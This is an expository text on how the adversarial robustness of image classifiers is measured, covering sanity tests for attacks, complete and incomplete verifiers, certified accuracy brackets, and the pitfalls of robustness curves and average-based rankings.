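k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, which makes the output jump between inputs that are very close together. Here the repair was expensive. It averaged the loss over 2,000 random points around the input, took more steps and returned the best point. Two indicators still fired afterward, so the remaining 9% may be too high as well.

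Deep neural rejection is a defense that rejects inputs instead of classifying them if they produce unusual values inside the network. In *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) designed an attack to get around the rejection rule. They also warned that an accuracy above zero at very large perturbations may mean that the attack failed. Even so, the re-evaluation, in which four of the defense's seven creators took part, reduced the accuracy from 75% to 3%.

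For four of the seven defenses, the better of the two APGD runs comes within 2 points of the repaired attack. The exceptions are k-winners-take-all, random transformations and JPEG compression, where the gradients are noisy, random or unavailable. Neither loss is reliable alone, since cross-entropy fails on distillation and the DLR loss does badly on both defenses that reject inputs. The DLR loss does badly on deep neural rejection because the scores for all classes can be almost equal far from the training data, which makes the loss's denominator nearly zero.

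As a control, the group ran PGD on an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. Accuracy under attack was 0% and 48%, respectively, and neither attack triggered any indicator.

### An alarm that may be too sensitive

Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six further image classifiers, five from RobustBench, and the sixth indicator fired for all six. For example, on the Carmon network from the AutoAttack comparison, APGD with the cross-entropy loss failed on 4 of 10 images even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable.

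Later results for the Carmon network do not support a strong reading of that conclusion. In 2025, Yu and colleagues used a rescaled loss they had designed to prevent one of the known failures, and measured an accuracy of 59.70% at 8/255, almost the same as AutoAttack's 59.53%. An attack can fail far from the original image and still search well within a small budget. There is more reason for concern about a network by Stutz et al., which kept 90% of its labels at 8/255 and on which the unlimited attack failed for all ten images.

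### Tests that a working attack should pass

Carlini and colleagues had already recommended several sanity tests in 2019. Most compare two attacks, one of which has all the other's options and more. If the stronger attack does worse, its search must have failed on some inputs.

- *Success should rise with the budget.* A budget of 8/255 allows every perturbation that 4/255 allows. The ballot classifier whose accuracy rose from 16.8% to 64.7% fails this test, as does the single step that worked in the one-feature example at 0.1 but not at 0.2.
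- *Iterated attacks should beat one-step attacks.* PGD can take the same step as the fast gradient sign method and then improve on it. If it does worse, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss after each step and trying a smaller step size.
- *An unbounded attack should reach 100%.* With no limit, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class.
- *Gradient attacks should beat attacks that use no gradients.* A white-box attacker is free to ignore the gradient, so extra knowledge cannot hurt.

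The unbounded attack is a particularly useful test because every image has an adversarial example when the perturbation has no limit, so each failure is the fault of the attack. At 8/255, nobody knows how many adversarial examples exist, so a failure may only mean that there was none to find. Reported distances can be checked in a similar way. On MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so a larger median for adversarial examples cannot be right.

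Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing gradient and gradient-free attacks input by input. An average can hide a group of images that only the gradient-free attack breaks, and those images are the best place to look for gradient masking. The k-winners-take-all network of Xiao et al., from the AutoAttack comparison, clearly fails this test. Passing the test doesn't rule out masking, though, because gradient-free attacks do poorly against randomized models.

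An even simpler check is to add random noise to the inputs. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random samples for each of about a hundred inputs. If any of these samples are misclassified on an input where the attack failed, the attack needs improvement. They also recommend attacking a similar model without the defense, because an attack that fails there too is probably broken.

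### Newer checks

Later researchers have tried to measure gradient masking rather than rely on yes-or-no tests for it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes several metrics for how strongly a network masks its gradients, on the grounds that masking is a matter of degree and a checklist doesn't show the shape of the loss.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review and testing framework, describes two recent sources of error. Li et al. found that some settings of TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, mask gradients and make the resulting networks look more robust than they are. Kassis et al. found that evaluations of diffusion-based purification, which uses an image-generating model to clean each input before classification, had computed gradients incorrectly. They released a tool that computes them correctly. *Auto-ART* concludes that no single procedure yet covers deterministic models,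 randomized models, models that combine text and images, and AI agents.

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, propose an audit that shows how weak a network can be on its most vulnerable inputs. They give a few training images a wrong label, train the network and then try to restore the original label with a small perturbation. With 1% of the images relabeled, the audit succeeded on 91.10% of those the network had learned, while a standard attack at the same budget of 8/255 succeeded on only 36.82% of ordinary images. Jung and Szyller deliberately chose images close to a decision boundary, and their true labels may well be easier to reach than a wrong one, so the gap does not mean that the standard attack missed half of the adversarial examples. The audit therefore cannot show whether a search on ordinary inputs has failed.

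### Why passing every test does not prove robustness

The sanity tests detect inconsistent results, so they can miss an attack that is consistently weak. An attack that always needs a perturbation three times as large as necessary would succeed on inputs A, B and C in the linear example at ℓ∞ distances of 0.15, 0.3 and 0.6 instead of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Its success rate would still rise with the budget and reach 100%, and it may well beat a one-step attack and random noise on a complicated network. Yet at a budget of 0.12, the measured accuracy would be 100%, when the true figure is 33%.

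*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a defense that passes a test for five common signs of gradient masking, even though masking is the main source of its apparent robustness. Many researchers had come to treat this test as complete, especially for defenses that add random noise to the network.

Carlini and colleagues call their checklist of recommendations "neither necessary nor sufficient" and say that some of the strongest defenses, including that of Mądry and colleagues, do not satisfy every item. According to Pintor and colleagues, a later study still found inflated robustness figures for 13 defenses published after the recommendations.

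Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none. Even if no indicator fires, a stronger attack may still lower the accuracy.

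## How can one tell that no adversarial example exists within the budget?

Ruling out an adversarial example requires a proof that covers every perturbation within the budget. For input C in the linear example, a little arithmetic was enough. For a neural network, researchers use a program called a verifier. A complete verifier takes a network, an input and a budget and, given enough time, returns either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists.

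### Splitting a network into linear pieces

In many networks, the only nonlinear parts are ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we know which ReLUs are active (have a positive input), the rest of the calculation is linear, and the lowest possible score is easy to find. A complete verifier can therefore treat each combination of active units as a separate case.

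Suppose that changing a single feature by r gives a small network these values:

h₁ = max(10r, 0)

h₂ = max(10r − 0.5, 0)

score = 0.7 − h₁ + 0.5 × h₂

The label is right if the score is zero or more. With a budget of 0.08, there are three cases:

| Active units | Range of r | Score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.08 to 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| h₁ only | 0 to 0.05 | 0.7 − 10r | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.05 to 0.08 | 0.45 − 5r | 0.05 |

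The fourth combination, h₂ without h₁, is impossible. The score stays positive in every case, which proves that no adversarial example exists within 0.08. With a budget of 0.1, the score in the last case can fall to −0.05, so r = 0.1 is a counterexample.

A network with 100 ReLUs can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, so a verifier has to rule out most of them without checking each one. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turn the whole problem into constraints for a standard optimization program. Let z be the input of a ReLU and y its output, and let l and u be lower and upper bounds on z within the budget. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU becomes

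y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u × a, y ≤ z − l × (1 − a), where a is 0 or 1

Setting a to 0 forces y to be 0, and setting it to 1 forces y to equal z. If l and u have the same sign, the unit can't switch between these cases, so a isn't needed. The solver then searches for a perturbation within the budget that gives a wrong class a higher score than the correct one.

The number of units that can switch affects the running time more than the size of the network does. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks of the same design, each with 4,804 ReLUs. On average, 121 units could switch in the first network, and the verifier took 3.5 seconds per image. In the second, 546 could switch, and it took 136 seconds.

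No known method can quickly rule out adversarial examples for every network. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within an ℓ∞ budget is NP-complete. Early verifiers were slow even on small networks. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), Reluplex could take a few hours to check one input on a network with 300 hidden units.

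A complete verifier can also measure the distance to the nearest adversarial example by binary search over budgets. In the example above, where the true distance is 0.09, the verifier would prove that the label is safe at 0.05, 0.075 and 0.0875, then find a counterexample at 0.09375. Each test halves the remaining range, so seven tests narrow it from 0.1 to less than 0.001.

### Cheaper certificates

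An incomplete verifier saves time by calculating a lower bound on the score instead of its exact minimum. If the bound is positive, no adversarial example exists within the budget. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

Of these methods, interval arithmetic needs the least computation, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). It tracks only the range of each value. With a budget of 0.08, h₁ lies between 0 and 0.8, and h₂ lies between 0 and 0.3. Combining the worst values gives a score of 0.7 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.1. This combination can't occur, because h₂ is 0.3 when h₁ is 0.8, but interval arithmetic ignores the connection. It can therefore certify budgets only up to 0.07, although the true distance is 0.09.

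The gap can be larger on real networks. Tjeng and colleagues found that the best ℓ∞ bound from several incomplete verifiers was less than half the true distance on small MNIST networks. Training a network to suit a particular verifier can reduce the gap. A binary search with an incomplete verifier, like the one for language-processing networks in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), finds the largest budget the verifier can certify, which is a lower bound on the true distance.

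Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The larger the majority, the larger the ℓ2 perturbation needed to change the result. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 and that label has a probability of at least 90% under the noise, the certified distance is about 0.32. The certificate is probabilistic because it relies on a sample of noisy copies, and it applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

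### A bracket around robust accuracy

Proofs and attacks bound robust accuracy from opposite sides. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that a verifier has proved safe within the budget. Every such input is robust, and no attack can flip a robust input, so

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Suppose a verifier certifies 600 of 1,000 inputs, and the classifier is wrong on 320 after an attack, including those it already got wrong. Certified accuracy is 60%, accuracy under attack is 68%, and the 80 inputs in between (8%) remain undecided. A better verifier could raise the 60%, and a better attack could lower the 68%.

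Both figures have to refer to the same classifier, inputs, norm and budget. Certificates for wrong labels don't count, since a verifier can also prove that a misclassified input keeps the same wrong label under every perturbation within the budget.

The undecided inputs tend to be those whose nearest adversarial example is close to the limit. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), which tries fast verifiers before slower ones, reports the highest average running time at intermediate budgets. The fast verifier failed on more inputs at those budgets, while at a larger budget many inputs were clearly not robust.

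*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six networks trained to be easy to certify. A complete verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. It failed to finish on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks. The last column below adds the share of unfinished tasks to the certified accuracy, which gives the upper end of the bracket.

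| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Certified | Unfinished | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
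| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

At 2/255, the standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide network could still be more robust because their ranges overlap. The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, so these results don't show which network is more robust in any of the three.

The certified accuracies at 8/255 are less than half the 75.28% that Bunzel's most robust model kept under attack. The figures come from different networks, and certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper estimate. But training networks to make proofs easier also lowers their accuracy on unaltered images, of which the two certified networks label only about 57% correctly.

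### How many adversarial examples does PGD miss?

For several MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists within the budget for every test image, so the upper and lower bounds on accuracy under attack are equal. Four of these networks have the same design but differ in the ℓ∞ budget they were trained for. The table gives accuracies, converted from the published error rates.

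| Budget | Earlier certificates | True robust accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% |
| 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% |
| 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% |
| 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% |

PGD's estimate of robust accuracy was almost exactly right at a budget of 0.1 but almost 10 percentage points too high at 0.4. PGD was most likely to miss an adversarial example when the nearest one was only just within the budget. AutoAttack, which did not exist yet, might have found some of the examples that PGD missed.

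### How close do attacks come to the smallest perturbation?

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues compared the distances found by Carlini and Wagner's attack with the true minimum distances. They tried to get each of ten MNIST images classified as each of the nine other digits. The network had fewer than 100 hidden units, and they also tested an adversarially trained version of it. For each of the 90 combinations of image and target, they started from the attack's result and ran a binary search with Reluplex until the range containing the minimum distance was narrower than 0.001.

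Many searches ran out of time. In the table, the gap is the average percentage by which Reluplex shortened the attack's perturbation.

| Network | Norm | Finished searches | Gap, finished only | Gap, all 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 | 11.6% | 6.0% |
| Ordinary | ℓ1 | 6 | 34.9% | 3.3% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ∞ | 81 | 11.6% | 10.6% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ1 | 64 | 6.3% | 4.5% |

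The attack was therefore within about 12% of the ℓ∞ minimum on average, where the minimum is known. In many cases, though, the attack settled in a local minimum and the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's distance, so its perturbation was about 1.4 to 1.7 times as large as necessary. Poor results also tended to occur together. For one image of a 9, the gap ranged from 21% to 47% across the targets.

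Averages over the finished searches can be misleading because these searches are not a random sample. On the ordinary network, the attack's mean ℓ∞ distance was 0.042 for the 38 finished searches and 0.063 for all 90, so its mean for the 52 unfinished searches must have been about 0.078. Reluplex mostly finished on the targets that were easiest to reach, and the attack may have done better or worse on the others.

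Including all 90 searches doesn't solve the problem, because for each unfinished search Carlini, Katz and colleagues used the shortest distance found before time ran out, which may be well above the minimum. The 6.0% figure is therefore a lower bound on the average gap for all 90 combinations. The published averages imply that Reluplex had shortened the perturbation by only about 2% on average in the unfinished searches.

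The same selection problem can distort comparisons between networks. Across the finished searches for each network, the mean minimum distance is 0.038 for the ordinary network and 0.193 for the adversarially trained one, about five times as large, but these averages cover different combinations. On the 35 combinations that Reluplex finished for both networks, the means are 0.039 and 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Adversarial training made the minimum distance smaller in seven of the 35.

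### A larger comparison

Marro and Lombardi repeated this kind of comparison with more than 2,200 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran seven attacks, one of which just added random noise, and kept the shortest successful perturbation for each image. They calculated the true ℓ∞ minimum with the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues.

The pool's mean distance was 4.09% too large on MNIST and 2.21% too large on CIFAR-10. The errors were predictable enough that a simple linear formula could estimate the true distance from the pool's result. With faster settings, the attacks did about equally well and took around 8 hours on one desktop computer. The full study, including the exact calculations, used about 45,000 processor-core hours.

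These results are encouraging, but the networks were small, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and none of the CIFAR-10 networks labeled more than 56% of unaltered images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also left out the cases where the verifier did not find the exact minimum, which averaged 11.95% of cases on MNIST and 16.30% on CIFAR-10. If the attacks did worse on those cases, the true gap is larger.

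A small error in distance usually causes only a small error in the success rate. If every distance is 4% too large, an attack at a budget of 0.1 misses only the inputs whose true distance is between about 0.096 and 0.1. The effect is larger if many inputs lie in that range.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Verifiers have improved greatly since Reluplex. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, finding proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. The tasks included aircraft controllers and power systems as well as image classifiers.

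The largest network was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its tasks. Some tasks allowed changes to only one pixel and others to every pixel, so this result doesn't mean that a verifier can certify such a network on most images at the usual budget of 4/255. On two CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the same program settled 160 of 200 tasks within the limit of 100 seconds each. The organizers of that test had removed the easiest images.

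The size of network that can be verified depends heavily on the budget and the training method. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier ran out of time on 0.31% of images for a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, trained to be easy to certify. On an MNIST network with 500 ReLUs, trained for a different kind of certificate, it left a gap of more than 16 percentage points between its lower and upper bounds on adversarial error. For ℓ0 budgets, *FocusBranch* (2026) describes a verifier that proved 99.8% of its tasks when an attacker could change three pixels, but 86.6% with five.

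### Can a proof be wrong?

Verifiers can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the early prototype Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. Some errors may also go unnoticed. On a test with small vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The test's creators had removed most images with known adversarial examples, so the test would probably not reveal a false proof.

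Rounding is another problem, because a proof usually treats a network as an exact mathematical function, while computers round the results in ways that depend on the precision and order of the operations. The competition's organizers therefore run each counterexample through the network again. If it works only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the program that found it gets full points, but the organizers don't use it to reject another program's proof.

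*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) demonstrates the problem with MNIST networks built to exploit it. One was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Leading verifiers did not account for all the ways such networks can run. An ordinary network's accuracy is very unlikely to change this much, but a proof for an input close to the decision boundary may not hold on every computer.

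## What does a curve over all budgets show that one number hides?

A success rate describes an attack at one budget, and at another budget the same attack may do much better or worse than other attacks. To show all budgets together, researchers plot accuracy under attack against the budget ε. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed this plot in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* and named it the robustness curve. They plotted error, which rises with the budget, but most later work plots accuracy instead.

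The accuracy curve starts at the clean accuracy, where ε is zero. Each correctly classified input then drops out at the size of its smallest successful perturbation. The usual measures can all be read off this curve:

- The height at ε is the accuracy under attack at that budget. Subtracting it from 1 gives the success rate over all inputs.
- The budget at which the curve falls to 50% is the median distance.
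- The area under the curve is the mean distance, provided that the attack eventually breaks every input.

The area under the curve equals the mean distance because each of the N inputs adds a strip of height 1/N that runs from zero to that input's distance. An input that the classifier already gets wrong adds nothing. If the attack never breaks some input, its strip never ends and the area is infinite, so the researcher has to cut the curve off at some maximum budget.

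Göpfert and colleagues also define a margin curve, which counts inputs whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The curve starts at zero error even for an inaccurate classifier.

### Two attacks on four inputs

Suppose two attacks are tried on the same four inputs, all correctly classified beforehand. To succeed, attack A needs perturbations of size 1, 2, 3 and 4, and attack B needs 2, 2, 2 and 6.

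| Budget | Accuracy under A | Accuracy under B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 to just under 2 | 75% | 100% |
| 2 to just under 3 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 to just under 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 to just under 6 | 0% | 25% |
| 6 or more | 0% | 0% |

At a budget of 1.5, A succeeds on 25% of the inputs and B on none. At 2.5, B succeeds on 75% and A on 50%. B also has the smaller median distance (2 against 2.5), but A has the smaller mean (2.5 against 3). A paper that reported only one of these numbers could name either attack as the stronger, depending on which number it reported.

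The mean favors A because B needed a perturbation of 6 on one input. If B had needed 4 there, the means would be equal, but B's success rate at any budget below 4 would not change.

### When the curves of real attacks cross

In *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compared two close relatives of PGD on CIFAR-10. The basic iterative method is PGD without the random start, and the momentum iterative attack adds part of the earlier steps to each new one. The momentum attack had the higher success rate at small ℓ2 distances, and the basic method had the higher rate at larger ones. The curves crossed where both attacks succeeded on nearly all images, so the reversal involved few images. Still, two researchers who each tested a single budget, one on either side of the crossing, would have disagreed about which attack was better.

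Wu and colleagues propose comparing areas instead:

1. State the range of budgets to compare.
2. Divide the range into parts, for example 5, 10 or 20.
3. Run each attack with several settings and keep its best result in each part.
4. Draw a curve through these points and compute the area under it.

The curve plots the success rate against the perturbation budget, so a larger area under it means a stronger attack. It shows the best result in each part of the budget range because a real attacker knows the budget in advance and can tune the attack to it. Someone trying to fool an intrusion detector has to make smaller changes if security staff are watching than if the system runs unattended.

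The third step favors attacks with many settings to try, and the fourth requires choosing the order of a polynomial to fit. Wu and colleagues use a fifth-order polynomial by default because lower orders produced success rates above 100% or below zero. They acknowledge that finding the right order takes trial and error. Minimum-norm attacks don't need this fitting, since the sorted distances already give the whole curve.

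Comparing areas also replaces the choice of a budget with the choice of a range. For attacks A and B, the areas under the accuracy curves (where smaller is better for the attacker) are:

| Range of budgets | A | B | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 2.5 | 3 | A |
| 0 to 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Tie |
| 2 to 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | B |

Areas measured on different classifiers are not comparable either, because the area depends on the classifier's clean accuracy (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Evaluators*). If an attack breaks every correctly classified input at exactly 0.2, the area is 0.18 for a classifier with 90% clean accuracy and 0.12 for one with 60%. The attack would seem stronger against the second classifier, although it needed perturbations of the same size. The optimality score, which a later section explains, corrects for this.

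### Classifiers change places too

Risse and colleagues attacked five small CIFAR-10 networks of the same design at three ℓ∞ budgets. The table gives the error under attack, so lower is better for the classifier.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Certified training | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
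| Wide margins in several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training gave the most robust network at 1/255 and the least robust of the four defended networks at 8/255. The error rates were measured with PGD, so the true rates may be higher. A stronger attack could reverse the 5-point gap between adversarial and certified training at 1/255, but is unlikely to reverse the 19-point gap at 8/255.

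Testing at a few more budgets doesn't fully solve the problem. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every budget on one list and the second at every budget on the other. Their construction needs only one feature. Suppose the negative inputs are at −11 and −14 and the positive ones at 12 and 13. One classifier puts its boundary at −10 and the other at 10, so both label everything correctly. The first boundary is 1 and 4 away from the negative inputs, and the second is 2 and 3 away from the positive ones. Under attack with a budget of 1.5, only the first classifier makes an error. At 3.5, the first makes one error and the second makes two. Adding more inputs at suitable distances can make the curves cross any number of times.

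Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at a single budget, and only five examined a wide range of budgets.

A curve can also show that a developer has trained a network for one particular budget. The curves bend at about 0.1 for two networks trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1, on MNIST and on a similar collection of clothing images. Risse and colleagues suggest that training may have pushed the decision boundary just past the budget and not much further. Testing only at 0.1 would make such a network look more robust than it is.

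### How unstable are the rankings?

Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defenses with AutoAttack at ten ℓ2 budgets. Seventeen of the defenses moved at least five places in the ranking across those budgets. On ImageNet, all ten defenses moved at least two places as the ℓ∞ budget varied.

Some of these shifts in rank reflect small differences in accuracy. Each test used 1,000 images, and at the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the defenses in 9th to 13th place had accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%, so a difference of 16 images can move a defense by four places. The order is also fairly stable over a narrower range of budgets. *GREAT Score* (2023) compared AutoAttack's rankings of CIFAR-10 models at budgets of 0.3 and 0.7 and found a rank correlation of 0.9485, where 1 would mean an identical order. The paper treats this as a sign that the ranking depends on the budget, though the dependence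 is mild.

Other reversals are too large to dismiss. Scionis and colleagues tested one defense trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together and another trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. At the standard ℓ2 budget, the first had an accuracy of 58.9% and the second 71.1%. At larger ℓ2 budgets their curves cross, and the first defense becomes more accurate.

### Ranking defenses by area

Scionis and colleagues rank defenses by the area under a curve, which avoids having to choose a budget. They run a set of minimum-norm attacks on every model and record the size of the smallest successful perturbation for each image. For each image, they then take the largest of these sizes across the models. The curve of these largest sizes, which they call the defense frontier, describes an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. A model's Defense Optimality Index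 is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier.

Suppose that two models have these distances on three images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Sum | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 86% |
| Model 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 71% |
| Frontier | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 100% |

Adding a third model that misclassifies the first two images but has a distance of 9 on the third raises the frontier's sum to 13. The indices of the first two models then fall to 46% and 38%, although neither model has changed. An index is therefore meaningful only within a fixed pool, which is why Scionis and colleagues have published their pool.

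The order of the first two models stays the same because all the areas are divided by the same number. The curves run until the frontier reaches zero, so each area is the model's mean distance, with misclassified images counted as zero. The ranking therefore has the strengths and weaknesses of any ranking by the mean. In the example, the new model comes first with 69%, even though it misclassifies two of the three images without any attack.

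A defense's rank can depend on the measure used. A CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ1 attacks ranked 14th of 20 by accuracy at the standard ℓ2 budget (62.2%), but third by area under the curve, because its accuracy falls more slowly as the budget grows. Scionis and colleagues warn that the area does not show where along the curve a defense is strong, and they advise users to look at the budgets that matter for their application.

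If one curve lies entirely below another, no such judgment is needed, and the comparison can be cheap. An attack's curve is an upper estimate, so more queries can only lower it. Scionis and colleagues give the example of a candidate defense whose ℓ∞ curve, after 4,000 queries per image, was already below that of an established defense after 12,000. They could reject the candidate without spending the other 8,000 queries. (The established defense's curve is also an upper estimate, so strictly the candidate has lost only under this set of attacks.)

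### The norm still has to be chosen

A curve covers every budget in one norm but gives little information about robustness in other norms. The network that ranked third by area in ℓ2 ranked 16th in ℓ∞, and the network that ranked first in ℓ∞ ranked 16th in ℓ2.

Changing the norm only stretches a linear classifier's curve, because the distances from inputs to the decision boundary all change by the same factor. But this factor differs between classifiers, so the curves of two linear classifiers can cross in one norm and not in another, as Risse and colleagues show.

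When the decision boundary is curved, switching norms can also change the shape of the curve over budgets. Göpfert and colleagues placed points around a parabola so that every point was exactly 1 away from it in ℓ2. The ℓ2 curve drops from 100% to zero in a single step at a budget of 1, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves fall in several steps.

### What an average rewards

The problem of the model that scores well on one image has a real counterpart in randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an input. Researchers often report the average certified radius, which is the mean distance within which the predicted label provably stays the same, counting wrong labels as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

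*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this average favors easy inputs. With noise of standard deviation 1, raising the share of noisy copies that get the right label from 99% to 99.9% increases an input's certified radius from 2.3 to 3.0. On an input where the share is zero, it would have to rise to 76% for the same gain.

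A classifier that always answers "cat" can have a higher average certified radius than a useful one. No perturbation changes its answer, so its radius on every cat is the largest that the usual procedure can certify, about 3.8. Its radius on every dog counts as zero because the label is wrong, so its average over equal numbers of cats and dogs is 1.9. A useful classifier that labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image correctly averages only about 1.3.

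Trained networks show a milder form of this. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at several ℓ2 radii, for noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Training method | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on noisy images | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0.562 |
| CAT-RS, the best earlier method | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 0.757 |
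| Sun and colleagues | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% | 0.760 |

Sun and colleagues designed their method to exploit the average radius as a metric, partly by discarding hard images during training. It set a new record for the average radius but has the lowest accuracy of the three at the two smallest radii. They also surveyed ten papers that claimed a new record with a customized model. Seven of these relied on the average alone and did not show an improvement at every radius.

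Attack distances don't rise steeply for easy inputs the way these certificates do, so a ranking by mean attack distance is probably less distorted. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at chosen radii instead of the average.

### The case for a single budget

That recommendation means fixing a budget first and then looking for the best model at that budget. A claim of robustness up to 8/255 depends only on the curve's height at 8/255, while the area under the curve also counts budgets that may not matter to anyone.

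Dong and colleagues compared two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, one of them trained with the TRADES variant. Under the basic iterative method, TRADES had the higher accuracy at 8/255 (56.8% against 48.3%) and the larger median distance (0.037 against 0.030). In their white-box tests, it was also ahead at a budget of 0.05 but behind at 0.15. They conclude that one budget cannot fully describe a defense. That is true, but TRADES is still the better of the two for most purposes, because 0.15 is almost five times the standard budget and above the 0.135 at which robustness on every CIFAR-10 image becomes impossible.

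Testing a single budget often takes fewer queries, since the attack can stop at its first success. In the ℓ2 tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack used between 195 and 7,566 queries on the CIFAR-10 networks, depending on the network's robustness, compared with 12,000 for the largest set of minimum-norm attacks. In the ℓ∞ tests, AutoAttack was also slightly stronger at its own budget, where the minimum-norm attacks matched or beat it on only 13 of 30 defenses.

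Comparing attacks at a standard budget works poorly if all of them break nearly every input or almost none. Brendel and colleagues therefore chose a separate ℓ∞ budget for each model and attack scenario, at which the best attack reduced accuracy to roughly 50%. This makes differences between attacks easy to see, but the resulting accuracies can't be compared across models because the budgets differ.

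Anyone who reports results at a single budget should choose the budget before seeing the results, because when two curves cross, a researcher who chooses afterward can pick one that favors either curve.

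## Which unequal conditions make one attack look better than another?

An attack can find smaller perturbations than another attack on every input and still look worse in a published comparison if the researchers ran or scored the two differently.

### Leaving out the failures

Suppose a researcher tries attacks A and B on the same 100 inputs, 50 of them easy and 50 hard. A changes the classifier's label for each easy input with a perturbation of size 0.5 and fails on all the hard ones. B succeeds on the easy inputs at 0.4 and on the hard ones at 2.0. B does better on every input, but its mean perturbation is 1.2 and A's is 0.5, because each mean counts only successes and A has none on the hard inputs.

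Other ways of scoring the same results put B ahead:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over each attack's own successes | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Mean over the inputs that both attacks flip | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Mean with each failure counted as 3 | 1.75 | 1.2 |
| Success rate at a budget of 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Inputs on which the attack needs the smaller perturbation | 0 | 100 |

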